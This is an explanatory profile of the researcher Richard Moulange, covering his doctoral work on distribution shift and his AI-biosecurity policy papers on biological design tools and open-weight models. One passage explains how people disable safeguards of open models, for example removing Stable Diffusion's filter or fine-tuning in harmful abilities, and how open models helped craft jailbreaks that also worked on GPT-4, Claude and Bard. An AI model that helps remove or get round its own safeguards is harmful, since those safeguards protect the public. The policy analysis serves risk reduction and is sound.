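# Richard Moulange: from machine learning research at Cambridge to AI and biosecurity policy

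## Career in outline and doctoral research at Cambridge

Richard Moulange is a British policy researcher who works on the biological risks of artificial intelligence (AI). He studied mathematics at Cambridge, stayed for a doctorate in machine learning for medicine, and moved into policy while he was still a student. He has worked mainly for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), an independent non-profit think tank in London focused on extreme risks. His field there is biosecurity, which means preventing, detecting and responding to the deliberate or accidental release of harmful biological agents. According to the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he is also a scientific contributor on AI and biology to the International AI Safety Report. Rob Wiblin interviewed him at length on the 80,000 Hours podcast in January 2026.

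Some of his posts have dates:

- 2022: president of the Cambridge University Science and Policy Exchange (CUSPE), a student-run society. He signed *Behaviour change and sustainability* (2022) with that title in February and *Bioelectronic medicine* (2022) in June.
- 2023: summer research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.
- October 2025: writing fellow of the magazine *Asterisk*. *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* (2025), which he published on 1 October, was his second post of the fellowship.
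- January 2026: on the staff of CLTR, where he had earlier been a contractor.
- After 16 January 2026: on secondment to the UK Government.

At some point before he finished his doctorate, he also worked as a technical governance research manager for the ERA:AI Fellowship, a training programme in AI safety and governance.

His job title at CLTR varies between sources. The Federation of American Scientists has two undated profiles of him, both headed *Richard Moulange*. He is "AI–Biosecurity Fellow" in one and "Senior AI–Biosecurity Fellow" in the other. The junior title probably came first, since that profile describes the GovAI summer as recent. Wiblin introduced him on the podcast as "AI–Biosecurity Policy Manager" but called him "Senior AI Policy Manager" in the episode's written summary. He may have changed post between the recording and the write-up, or one of the two titles may be a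 mistake.

### Language models, biological tools and uplift

Moulange's policy work deals with two kinds of AI model. A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns mainly from text. A biological tool, called a "biological design tool" in papers from 2023, learns from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and predicts or designs biological molecules. The biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink drew the distinction that year in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*. He thought the two posed different risks, because LLMs might make existing knowledge accessible to more people, while biological design tools might extend what skilled people can do.

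The distinction between them depends on the data, not the design of the software. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Moulange gave the example of Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute in the United States. It handles the four letters of the genetic code much as ChatGPT handles words, and he calls it a "genomic language model", but by the definition above it is still a biological tool. So is AlphaFold, a more specialised model that predicts protein structures.

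Uplift is how much more a person or group can achieve with AI than with the other resources they have, so a claim of uplift means little without a stated comparison. Moulange complained in the interview that published tests of AI models in biology use inconsistent comparisons, with one developer comparing a new model with an earlier model, another with a novice, and another with the best human team. Uplift can also apply to defenders. In his October 2025 post, Moulange wanted randomised trials of how far AI helps expert biological defenders, modelled on existing trials with undergraduates.

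### Degrees and doctoral topic

Moulange took the MMath, a mathematics degree that runs to master's level, at Trinity College, and specialised in statistics and machine learning in the final year. He then began a PhD at the Medical Research Council (MRC) Biostatistics Unit in Cambridge, where Sach Mukherjee and Oscar Rueda supervised him. His University of Cambridge student page, *Mr Richard Moulange*, lists his interests as transfer learning for cancer genomics and using causal inference to make AI models of cancer reflect specific biological knowledge.

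Transfer learning means fitting a model to a problem with plentiful data and then adapting it to a related problem with little data. It is useful in cancer genomics, where a laboratory can measure thousands of genes in each tumour but a study of one cancer type may have only a few hundred patients. A model with that many inputs and that few cases will fit patterns that are due to chance. Fitting the model to a larger dataset first helps, provided that dataset resembles the smaller one in relevant ways.

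That proviso seems to have been his main interest. A second student profile, the Centre for Science and Policy's *Richard Moulange*, describes him as keen to understand how AI systems could generalise across healthcare settings, which they would have to do before the National Health Service (NHS) could use them at scale. The later profiles from the Federation of American Scientists list out-of-distribution robustness, meaning good performance on data unlike the training data, and one of them adds causal learning. The topic fitted the work of the MRC Biostatistics Unit, which has a research theme in machine learning that aims to combine flexible AI methods with robustness, interpretability and scientific understanding. Mukherjee has been a research professor in machine learning for biomedicine at Cambridge since 2020, and has also headed the statistics and machine learning group at DZNE, the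 German Center for Neurodegenerative Diseases, since 2015, according to DZNE's *Curriculum Vitae*.

The thesis does not appear to be public. Moulange's entry in the CSauthors bibliography of computer science lists five papers from 2023 to 2025 and no thesis. Four concern AI governance and safety, including one on "reliance drills" for monitoring how far people depend on AI systems and one on the safety of multilingual models. Both Federation of American Scientists profiles describe him as a PhD candidate, and Wiblin introduced him in January 2026 as having the degree, so he finished in between. The methods he developed in the thesis, and how well they worked, are unknown, but the problem he worked on and the case for using causal methods on it are well understood.

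### Distribution shift and causal features

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Samantha Ip, who develops models for early cancer detection at Cambridge, writes in *How can we… use LLMs to automate and optimise scientific workflows?* (2025) that it can come from changes in the population or in clinical practice, or from outside events such as the COVID-19 pandemic. *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* (Azizmalayeri, 2026) adds differences in how institutions collect their data.

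Write X for what the model receives about a patient, such as gene measurements, and Y for the diagnosis. The data at any hospital follow a joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

P(X) describes which kinds of patient come to a hospital and what their measurements look like. P(Y | X), which a diagnostic model is trained to estimate, is the probability of each diagnosis given those measurements. Either can differ between hospitals.

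If only P(X) changes, statisticians call this covariate shift. For example, the second hospital might have older patients, while a given set of measurements still implies the same chance of cancer. The rule the model was trained to learn remains correct, but the model may have learned it badly for patients who were rare in the training set. More data from older patients, or more weight on the few already in the training set, can fix that. A change in P(Y | X) is more damaging because the same measurements now imply a different chance of cancer, and no amount of extra data from the first hospital will reveal it.

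Suppose, for example, that half the patients at each of two hospitals have a certain cancer. The first hospital happens to process most of its tumour samples on one machine and most of its healthy samples on another, and the choice of machine leaves a faint trace in the data. This artefact matches the diagnosis in 95% of cases. The second hospital assigns samples to machines without regard to diagnosis, so there the artefact matches in 50% of cases, no better than chance. A causal marker, a genetic change that helps cause the cancer, matches the diagnosis in 80% of cases at both hospitals.

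A developer who has data only from the first hospital will prefer the artefact, which classifies 950 of every 1,000 patients correctly, compared with 800 for the marker. At the second hospital the artefact classifies only 500 correctly, while the marker still classifies 800 correctly. Giving the model both features does not solve the problem. Suppose the two features err independently and a patient has the artefact but not the marker. At the first hospital the artefact multiplies the odds of cancer by 19 (0.95 ÷ 0.05) and the missing marker divides them by 4 (0.80 ÷ 0.20), which leaves odds of 4.75 to 1, or a probability of about 83%. The model would also report 83% at the second hospital, where the artefact carries no information and the true probability is 20%.

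The failure is also hard to anticipate. The artefact appears in exactly half of all samples at both hospitals, so checking its frequency would not reveal the problem. Staff would need either confirmed diagnoses from the second hospital or a check on how features occur together. The artefact and marker agree in 77% of patients at the first hospital and 50% at the second.

The causal marker will probably hold up at a new hospital because the chance that a genetic change leads to a tumour depends on biology, which patients take with them from one hospital to the next. The artefact's link with cancer depends on how one laboratory sorts its samples, and the next laboratory may well sort them differently. The causal marker isn't guaranteed to hold up, however. If the genetic change causes cancer mainly in smokers, and one city has far more smokers, the marker's link with the diagnosis will also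 shift unless the model accounts for smoking.

Mukherjee himself has cautioned against relying too heavily on causation. At a workshop on cancer detection in Cambridge in June 2024, Ip reports, he argued that models of biological mechanism do not always predict best. A marker that is only a by-product of disease can carry a stronger signal, and if it is stable it may be the better choice. In the example, a protein that the tumour sheds into the blood might cause nothing but match the diagnosis in 90% of cases at both hospitals. It would then predict better than the causal marker at both. The second hospital needs a stable link, and a causal explanation is one good reason to expect stability, though not the only one. Mukherjee suggested adaptive models that combine causal and non-causal information, particularly where data are limited.

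Another speaker, Michel Besserve of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, raised the practical problem that there is little data from interventions, in which somebody changes one thing and records what follows. Without such data, it is hard to tell a cause from a by-product.

### A test of causal inference with a language model

Genetics is one field with large amounts of such data, and the only machine learning paper in Moulange's bibliography uses them. In *Large Language Models for Zero-shot Inference of Causal Structures in Biology*, Newsham, Kovačević and colleagues (2025) asked whether a small LLM could infer which genes influence which others without being given any experimental results. Moulange is one of three joint first authors, and Mukherjee is the last author. It is unclear whether the work went into his thesis.

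The team took the correct answers from a published experiment on more than 2.5 million human cells, in which other researchers had suppressed one gene at a time and measured the activity of the rest. If suppressing gene A significantly changed the activity of gene B, the team drew an arrow from A to B, though the effect may be indirect, through other genes. They did this for 100 genes that often appear in cancer research, which gives 9,900 ordered pairs. For each pair, they prompted Gemma 2, Google's nine-billion-parameter LLM, for a probability that the first gene affects the second.

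They scored the answers by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen true arrow receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen absent one. Guessing would score 0.5. The plain prompt scored 0.587, and the best prompt, which also named the kind of measurement and the type of leukaemia the cells came from, scored 0.625. Scores from STRING, a standard database of protein associations, reached only 0.460.

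More surprisingly, adding extracts from the scientific literature about the two genes made the results worse in nearly every setting. The model could use such text. For one pair of genes, it gave the true direction a probability of 0.25 from the names alone and at least 0.75 when the prompt included passages describing the link. But across all the pairs, Newsham and colleagues found no significant association between the existence of literature on a pair and a causal effect in the experiment. They suspect that the published findings came from other cells and conditions and were not specific enough. That resembles the hospital problem, in which knowledge from one setting carried over badly to another. Asking the model to reason step by step did not help either.

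A score of 0.625 is a weak signal, as the paper acknowledges, and it is the best of 35 combinations in the main comparison, all scored against the same experiment. Selection alone does not explain the result, since five of the seven prompts without gene-specific text scored above 0.6. Outperforming STRING is weaker evidence, because that database gives one symmetrical score per pair and is not designed to record causes. The team presented the result as a lower bound, which was reasonable given that they used a small model from 2024. They argued that even a weak signal could be useful, because there are so many possible causal networks that slight guidance narrows the search.

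### The Science and Policy Exchange

Moulange was already doing policy work alongside the doctorate. PhD students and postdoctoral researchers founded CUSPE in 2012 to build links between early-career scientists and government officials, according to the Centre for Science and Policy, a Cambridge body with a similar purpose. The society publishes a peer-reviewed journal and runs a yearly programme with Cambridgeshire County Council. The programme began in 2016, according to the council's *CUSPE Policy Challenges*. Researchers spend six months on questions from councillors and senior officers, then report with recommendations.

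The two pieces Moulange signed as president in 2022 are reports of events, so the opinions in them are mostly other people's. The February piece covers a seminar on behaviour change and net zero. The June piece describes a tour of a bioelectronics laboratory for policy officials, where the discussion turned to implants that relieve pain or tremor and the possibility that further advances could compromise human autonomy. Moulange reported that the researchers wanted firm strategic and regulatory frameworks for the field.

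His own concerns are clearer in his student profile at the Centre for Science and Policy, which is undated but comes from his presidency. He is described there as "especially concerned about catastrophic risk mitigation", with unsafe AI, a large-scale nuclear exchange, engineered pandemics and extreme climate change as examples, and as interested in longer-term thinking in government. AI and engineered pandemics are listed separately, but by the summer of 2023 he was working on the two together at GovAI, where, he told 80,000 Hours, he was the only fellow "doing bio at the time".

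## The 2023 papers on open models and biological design tools

Moulange entered the field through the GovAI fellowship. He told 80,000 Hours that his choice of subject had "worked out pretty well" for his career, perhaps because it was so rare then. He co-wrote two papers there, one about governing biological tools and the other about when developers of large general-purpose models should let anyone download them.

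He later helped other people into the same work. ERA's staff page lists his job as research manager alongside his CLTR fellowship and doctorate, so he seems to have done all three at once. ERA has since started a fellowship on AI and biosecurity with the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub. ERA's *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship* describes it as eight weeks of full-time, funded research. Moulange supports the programme and helped choose its reading list, which he admits includes a lot of CLTR papers.

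### Why rules for language models fit biological tools badly

In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023), Moulange, Alexanian, Max Langenkamp, Samuel Curtis and Morgan Livingston argued that the rules governments were then drafting for LLMs would not work well for biological tools. The paper appeared at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

They warned that accurate predictions reduce the laboratory testing a project needs, which helps a weapons programme as much as a vaccine developer, and that design tools might lead to agents more harmful than any now known. They knew of no public record of anyone using such a tool to cause harm. They expected the risk to come first from skilled, well-resourced people in state-sponsored weapons programmes or existing research facilities, and to spread to less skilled people as the tools became easier to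 use.

In 2023 several governments were planning to oversee LLMs through computing power. Only a few companies can afford the chips needed to train the largest models, and models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable. Biological tools are far cheaper to train. Moulange and colleagues cited a report that GPT-4 had cost about $63 million to train. By contrast, they estimated that training RoseTTAFold, a popular open tool that predicts protein structures, cost about $10,000. It took four weeks on eight chips and used no more than 3.7 × 10²⁰ operations by their estimate.

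President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, did set a special threshold for biology. Developers had to report any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10²³ operations, compared with 10²⁶ for other models. Even so, RoseTTAFold fell well short of it:

10²³ ÷ (3.7 × 10²⁰) ≈ 270

A developer could therefore use about 270 times as much computing as RoseTTAFold needed, at a cost of roughly $2.7 million at the same prices, before having to report anything. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Developers of the largest biological models no longer had to report them to the Government, but nothing changed for tools of RoseTTAFold's size, which were already below the threshold.

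Biological tools also have different developers, mainly academic laboratories and start-ups around the world, whereas a handful of mostly American companies build the leading LLMs. The White House could begin its voluntary commitments with seven of those companies. A regulator of biological tools would have many more developers to find and check, and strict rules in one country might push the work abroad. Small laboratories also lack the money and expertise for good cybersecurity.

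Existing law did not offer an easy substitute either. US export controls exempt much published software and "fundamental research", though the Commerce and State Departments treat material on the internet differently. Almost all open-source licences free the developer from liability for misuse.

The hardest problem was deciding which tools to regulate, since most pose little risk and regulating them all would slow useful research. Moulange and colleagues called for a precise definition of a "biological design tool of concern" but did not offer one. The nearest precedent, a US policy listing worrying kinds of experiment, was contested and under revision.

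### The 25 measures

The paper's main contribution is a menu of 25 measures in six areas. Italics mark the seven that the authors thought most promising.

- Responsible development: wider review of dual-use research, to include experiments that generate data for risky tools; licences to train or release such tools; greater liability for developers; voluntary commitments; export controls; and publication norms, such as holding back a model until someone has assessed its risks.
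- Risk assessment: *evaluations for dangerous capabilities*; red-teaming, in which testers look for weaknesses in a tool and its safeguards; and automatic monitoring for misuse, with people reviewing suspicious cases.
- Transparency: statements by developers on why a release is safe enough; reports to regulators on what a model can do; *ways for users to report vulnerabilities*, perhaps for a reward; and watermarks that help investigators trace a design.
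- Access management: leaving some hazardous material out of training data; agreements on how people may use a dataset; *structured access*, usually through a hosted service that can shut out a user; *know-your-customer checks* on who users are and whether they have a legitimate purpose; *screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA*; and filters on a model's inputs and outputs.
- Cybersecurity: protecting public biological databases from tampering; protecting unreleased models from theft and leaks; and *securing laboratory equipment*, including benchtop machines that make DNA.
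- Resilience: public computing for pandemic research, on condition that users follow good practice; *government-funded infrastructure for sharing models safely*; and money for countermeasures, such as better detection of new pathogens.

The authors chose the seven measures using their own judgment of what was feasible and would reduce risk most. They did not estimate what any measure would cost, and they described the proposals as theoretical and in need of testing. They acknowledged that hosting a tool in the cloud can be too expensive for a small non-commercial laboratory, so they wanted governments to pay for shared infrastructure. They thought filters would probably work less well on designs unlike anything in nature.

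A bigger limitation is that structured access and know-your-customer checks do not work once anyone can download the whole model. DNA screening and equipment security still work, because they apply when somebody turns a digital design into physical material. Since many biological tools are already public, these two are the more reliable measures on the list.

The measures also address only some of the early risk the paper describes. Moulange and his co-authors expected the first threats to come from state weapons programmes and people inside research facilities. A state programme could train a tool of RoseTTAFold's size for itself, and in the 2026 interview Moulange said that DNA screening is not meant to stop states, most of which can make their own DNA. The measures would do more against a rogue scientist or a small group.

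### The case for and against open release

Moulange was the third of 22 authors on the other paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), which notes that being an author does not mean endorsing every claim. The paper considers general-purpose models that match or beat people at a broad range of mental tasks. It calls a model "open-source" if anyone can download its design and trained parameters, whatever the licence. Such models are now usually called open-weight.

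They took three arguments for openness seriously but thought each was weaker for the most advanced AI than for ordinary software:

- Outside scrutiny. More people can look for faults, and some safety research requires changing a model's internals. But a developer can also give vetted auditors that access.
- Faster progress. Open models help people most in finding new uses and adapting models to them. They help less in advancing the most capable systems, since training one already cost between $10 million and $100 million.
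- Wider control. Outsiders can adapt a model to their own needs without depending on a large company. But the company can fold their improvements back into its products, and the general public gains little say over how anyone governs AI.

The first argument against open release is that a developer can't recall a model once people have copied it, or make them install a safer version. Users can also remove safeguards, and deleting one line of code was enough to disable the safety filter in the image generator Stable Diffusion. With enough skill and computing power, users can fine-tune a model (train it a little more) to add harmful abilities. Open models can help people attack closed ones too. Researchers used two open models to develop a method of defeating safeguards that also worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard.

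Cost does little to prevent misuse, because running a model is much cheaper than training it. Seger and colleagues estimated that training Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million, but that using it to answer a 750-word prompt cost at most six cents.

Defenders of openness reply that publishing software usually helps the people fixing flaws more than the people exploiting them. Seger and colleagues accepted this for software, where attackers would probably find the flaws anyway and an automatic update can repair them, but they doubted that it holds for advanced AI. Nobody fully understands how the models work, so repairs are slow and partial. A safety update may also remove a capability that users want, which gives them a reason not to install it. They called this conclusion tentative, and it depends on future defences as well as on the model.

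"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" argued that some future models would be too risky to release openly, at least at first. It did not propose a ban, and it stated explicitly that it was not calling any existing model too dangerous. It recommended that developers decide whether to release a model after a risk assessment that includes what others could turn it into. It also called for shared standards for releasing each component of a model, and for governments to be ready to enforce safety rules through liability, licences or fines where the stakes were high.

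They suggested several alternatives to open release. A developer can release a model in stages, starting with smaller versions, or let only approved researchers download it. It can offer researchers an interface that gives them more freedom to modify the model, or pay members of the public to report safety problems. They acknowledged that these options have drawbacks. Meta had restricted its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and it leaked within a week. When OpenAI tried rewarding safety reports, it received more than 1,500 submissions but learned little that its own testers had not found. They also suggested that an independent body decide who gets access, because companies might favour friendly auditors.

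Seger and colleagues left narrow biological tools out of their analysis, though they urged similar care with them. Their argument only partly applies to these tools. They discounted some benefits of openness because outsiders lack the money and computing to work at the frontier. In biology, academic laboratories have the means to build much of the frontier themselves, which makes open release more valuable. The alternatives are also harder to run, because a university group has no cloud business through which to offer controlled access. The danger may also be greater, but the case for restricting biological tools then has to rest on that danger, rather than on the claim that openness has little benefit.

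### The cost to science and the problem of timing

The main objection to limiting access is that it would burden academic science for little gain. Researchers need open code and models to check and build on each other's work, and many biological tools are already public. Wiblin raised the second point with Moulange in 2026, suggesting that access controls were mostly a "delaying tactic".

To limit the burden, Moulange and colleagues proposed in 2023 that rules apply only to tools with real potential for misuse, and that governments pay for the infrastructure small developers need. In 2026 Moulange added that most research combining AI and biology could carry on unaffected. He gave the example of his own doctoral work, in which he built models to help diagnose and treat breast cancer, and said he struggled to see how anyone could misuse them. He said the risk lies mainly in part of virology,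 and that a small number of virologists might feel real constraints. He compared them with nuclear physicists, who accept controls that other physicists do not face.

I can see why the comparison appeals, but it leans on the definition that the 2023 paper lacked.

 Nuclear physicists know which materials and designs the law covers. A biologist would need an equally clear list of tools and data.

Moulange did not accept that every powerful system will eventually become public. He argued that if AI becomes a source of national power, governments may control some of it as they control nuclear technology, and that an attack using AI could change opinion quickly. This political forecast doesn't address tools that people have already downloaded. His other point is stronger. He cited work by the research institute RAND Europe, which found that data was the most promising place to intervene because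 the most dangerous future tools would need experiments that nobody has yet run. Scientists can still decide not to run them or not to publish the results.

Moulange is pessimistic that safeguards built into open models can ease the dilemma. The best evidence he knew of for such safeguards came from a team that trained an LLM without hazardous material, then found that weeks of further training did not fully restore the missing knowledge. He expects this protection to weaken because, by his rough estimate, the computing available to developers grows tenfold a year, which would make the same retraining a hundred times cheaper in two years. He proposed giving a technical group about 12 months to find a better safeguard, after which policymakers should stop counting on one.

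### Managed access in 2026

Managed access means checking users' identity and purpose before giving them a tool or its riskier functions. The idea has outlasted the 2023 order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has produced a framework for it. Moulange's CLTR colleague Paul-Enguerrand Fady discussed it, along with know-your-customer checks and DNA screening, in the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Shifts the Offense-Defense Balance in Biosecurity with Paul-Enguerrand Fady*.

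Moulange's view in January 2026 was more positive than Wiblin's. He thought managed access could help both security and science, because it also means getting good tools to the right people. Very few members of the public need to modify a viral protein, so a check wouldn't burden them. Google DeepMind already asks researchers to apply by email for AlphaProteo, its protein design tool. Moulange saw that as proof that restriction can work, though he thought an email address and a few checks were not enough. He wanted developers of the most advanced biological tools to assess the risks before release, and even before they start building. He said "I don't buy it" about the assumption that the benefits of openness always outweigh the downsides.

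For LLMs, which hundreds of millions of people use, he preferred trusted-tester schemes. Companies would give vetted biodefence researchers new models before public release, including versions without the usual refusals. Governments could rely on existing security clearances, such as the UK's Counter Terrorist Check. He said biosecurity specialists he knew had asked companies for this kind of access and received a disappointing response.

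In his written summary of the interview, Wiblin calls access controls "useful but not sufficient alone". Moulange did not use those words, but they fit what he said. He wanted several layers of defence, and he thought the more robust approach was defensive acceleration, which means developing technology that helps defenders more than attackers.

He also raised a problem that neither 2023 paper had addressed. AI agents may soon write new biological tools on request, using public data and a little computing power. If capable agents are openly available, restricting who can use a particular tool will achieve little, because a user could have an agent build another. Securing the agents would also secure the tools, but only if everyone works through a few well-guarded agents.

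## Assessing misuse risk at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

CLTR was already working on AI and biology when Moulange joined it as a contractor. Cassidy Nelson leads its biosecurity policy. Sophie Rose, an epidemiologist by training, has worked there on tracing genetic engineering to its source and on rules for DNA synthesis, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Sophie Rose*. CLTR's *Our Team* page from May 2024 lists both of them, but not Moulange or his other main co-author, James Smith. Smith now leads work at the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which is concerned with bacteria built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Nobody has made such bacteria, but immune systems might fail to recognise them.

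The four of them studied which biological tools are most open to misuse and which people AI would help most in misusing biology.

### The risk chain

In 2023 Nelson and Rose published *AI-Facilitated Biological Weapon Development*. They divided an attack into steps, from malicious intention to deliberate release, and considered how AI tools might affect each. They also sorted biological tools by capability, maturity and potential for misuse. In *Report launch*, they said they wanted to avoid either overstating or overlooking the threat.

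Nelson had already written about this chain of steps with Anders Sandberg in 2020. An attacker has to complete every step, so the chances multiply. If there are five independent steps and an attacker has a 50% chance at each, the chance of completing all five is about 3.1%. If AI raises the chance at one step to 75%, the total rises to 4.7%, which is one and a half times as high but still low. If the attacker has no chance at one step, help with the other four makes no difference. Much of the later disagreement about AI and biology is over how close laboratory work comes to being a step that attackers cannot complete.

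### Advice to the UK Government

In 2024 all four considered what the UK should do about biological tools. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, made three recommendations:

- The AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute, should regularly assess the risks of biological tools by reviewing scientific literature and consulting experts.
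- The Institute and UK Research and Innovation, a public research funder, should fund and carry out research on technical safeguards. For example, a tool might refuse requests involving pathogens with high pandemic risk, or reserve some functions for certain users.
- The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology should write guidelines for responsible development and ask developers to follow them voluntarily.

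This list is much shorter than the 25 measures Moulange and his GovAI co-authors had set out a year earlier, and it includes no new laws. Smith and colleagues thought that nobody yet understood the risks, or the ways to reduce them, well enough to decide what a law should cover. The 2023 paper counted evaluations for dangerous capabilities among its seven most promising measures, but the CLTR paper argued that they were not currently a practical way to assess biological tools and substituted a literature review.

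### The Global Risk Index

CLTR and RAND Europe then carried out such a review and published it in September 2025 as the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*. Moulange is the second of six authors, after Toby Webster and before Barbara Del Castello, James Walker, Sana Zakaria and Nelson. The reference lists in the October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* and in *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether AI models refuse dangerous requests in biology, confirm the authorship.

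Zakaria (2026) describes the method in *Global Risk Index*. The team defined eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, searched for tools in each, and shortlisted the most advanced. They looked at where and when the tools had appeared and which steps of the risk chain the tools affected. They then assessed the shortlisted tools for misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability, and combined the results into a composite score.

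Zakaria's total is 1,131 tools from 76 countries. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review that cites the Index, gives 1,107. The reason for the difference is unclear, but both give the same shortlist of 57. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the team rated 13 of those "Red", the level at which it recommended action, and 15 "Amber", which means they need case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. The Red tools are 23% of the shortlist, and probably a much smaller share of all biological tools, since the team picked the 57 for being state of the art.

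Chan and colleagues report that 82.5% of the 57 tools had at least one open component, and that 8 of the 13 riskiest (61.5%) were fully open. Moulange told 80,000 Hours that by "fully open" he meant that anyone could get the data, the code and the trained parameters.

The 61.5% needs some care because availability seems to count towards the composite score, which would make an open tool more likely to be rated Red. More tellingly, the team found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility. Developers of the more dangerous tools were apparently no more cautious about releasing them than other developers.

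The Index does not name the tools it rates, presumably to avoid helping anyone find them, according to *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026). This precaution is sensible, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the ratings.

The Index would also date quickly, since most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is now developing a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which it plans to update continuously. An LLM will help sort new tools before experts review them. The public will see summaries, and trusted government users will see more detail. RAND also plans a calculator that developers can use to estimate the risk of their own tools, though it won't certify any tool as safe.

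Even an up-to-date list of tools would not bring them under the law. In 2023, Nelson and Rose warned that developers might exploit loopholes if oversight covered too narrow a range of models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gap in the European Union's AI Act. ESM3, a leading protein model, was trained with about ten times the amount of computation that the European Commission's guidelines treat as a sign of a general-purpose model. But under the guidelines, such a model should also generate human language, and ESM3 generates proteins, so the Act's duty to assess and reduce the most serious risks does not seem to apply to its developer. A 2025 paper that Moulange co-wrote also found the Act poorly suited to specialised models.

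### Five classes of attacker

Moulange and his CLTR colleagues took up the question of who gains most in *The near-term impact of AI on biological misuse*, published in July 2024. As he described it to 80,000 Hours, they divided potential attackers into five classes:

- Novices, who have little training in biology or AI and few resources.
- Highly capable individuals, who have a PhD or more in one field but not in everything an attack would need. His example was Bruce Ivins, a US biodefence scientist who was allegedly behind the anthrax attacks of 2001, though nobody has established this with certainty.
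- Somewhat capable groups.
- Moderately capable groups.
- Highly capable groups. From one class of group to the next, there are more people, more money and more expertise, and a better chance of evading the police or hacking an AI company.

They forecast that over the two years to mid-2026 AI would most help groups with capabilities between those of novices and the strongest groups. The strongest groups had little to gain, because the Soviet programme could already produce pandemic viruses in the 1980s. Novices would mostly fail even with AI's help.

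The argument about the strongest groups applies only to known threats. In 2026 Moulange said he was "deeply, deeply worried" that AI could help states make something worse than any existing virus. He also pointed out that some states are less capable than others. By the US State Department's public assessments, North Korea cannot do everything that the most sophisticated programmes could. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a similar concern. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the company could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. This is weaker than evidence that the model would help them.

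### The S-curve

Wiblin, who disclosed that his wife works with Moulange and had co-written some of the papers under discussion, described the argument as a graph of an attacker's chance of success against their expertise. The graph is an S-shaped curve, flat at the left, where people fail whatever help they get, and at the right, where they succeed anyway. A little help makes a large difference only in the steep middle. Moulange accepted this description and said that the 2024 report should perhaps have included the graph.

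An invented example shows what follows from it. Let s be an attacker's skill relative to the difficulty of the task, and use the standard logistic curve for the chance of success:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Suppose AI adds 1 to everyone's skill.

| Attacker | Skill | Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain in percentage points | Success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | −4 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
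| Middle | 0 | 50% | 73% | 23 | 1.5 |
| Top | 4 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 | 1.01 |

AI raises the middle attacker's chance of success by the most percentage points, as CLTR forecast, but the novice's chance rises most in proportion. Novices are also more numerous. The middle attacker's percentage-point gain is about eight times the novice's, so AI causes more additional successes among novices if more than eight of them make an attempt for every middle attacker who does. The forecast could therefore be correct about individuals even if novices carried out most of the added attacks. However, a success by a capable group might do far more harm, which would be a reason to watch middle attackers.

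The example also assumes that AI helps everyone equally, which Moulange doubts. He compared biology with programming, where he thinks the coding assistant Claude Code helps software engineers much more than people who have never written code. If AI adds only 0.5 to the novice's skill, the novice's chance of success rises from 1.8% to 2.9%, and it would take about 20 novices to match the extra successes of one middle attacker.

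The skill level at which AI helps most depends on the task. Wiblin suggested that only a state programme would be close enough to making mirror bacteria for AI to make a difference, and Moulange added the best academic laboratories. For the simplest attacks, novices might gain most.

A bigger change would come if AI carried out the work instead of giving advice. Moulange gave the example of a specialist in bacteria who wants to work with viruses. Coaching helps somewhat, but an AI agent that can run the virology software itself helps much more. The more steps AI can complete alone, the more people can attempt an attack, possibly including less skilled people.

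A single scale of skill also leaves out many differences between attackers. Zhang proposes describing them by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A wealthy group with no biologists and a lone virologist with no money might both belong in the middle of CLTR's scale, but they would need different help.

### Tacit knowledge and the evidence since 2024

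For years, people doubted that chatbots could help anyone make a weapon mainly because doing so takes tacit knowledge, the practical laboratory know-how that is hard to learn from written sources. SecureBio, a US non-profit, tested part of this knowledge with the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. Virologists wrote the questions, many of which include an image. In a typical question, the test-taker reads about an experiment that went wrong and has to identify why. Questions often have about ten possible answers, several of which may be right, and a partly correct selection scores nothing.

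Virologists answering questions in their own areas of expertise scored 22.1%, and the best model scored 43.8%, according to Chan and colleagues. Moulange added that the best teams of experts scored about 40%. He thinks the result refuted the claim that tacit knowledge would always be a barrier, and he was frustrated that he kept meeting security experts who had never heard of the result. The test is strong evidence about troubleshooting, which people can put into words, but Moulange acknowledged that it does not measure manual skill. Chan and colleagues also caution that a high score does not show that anyone could complete a whole experiment.

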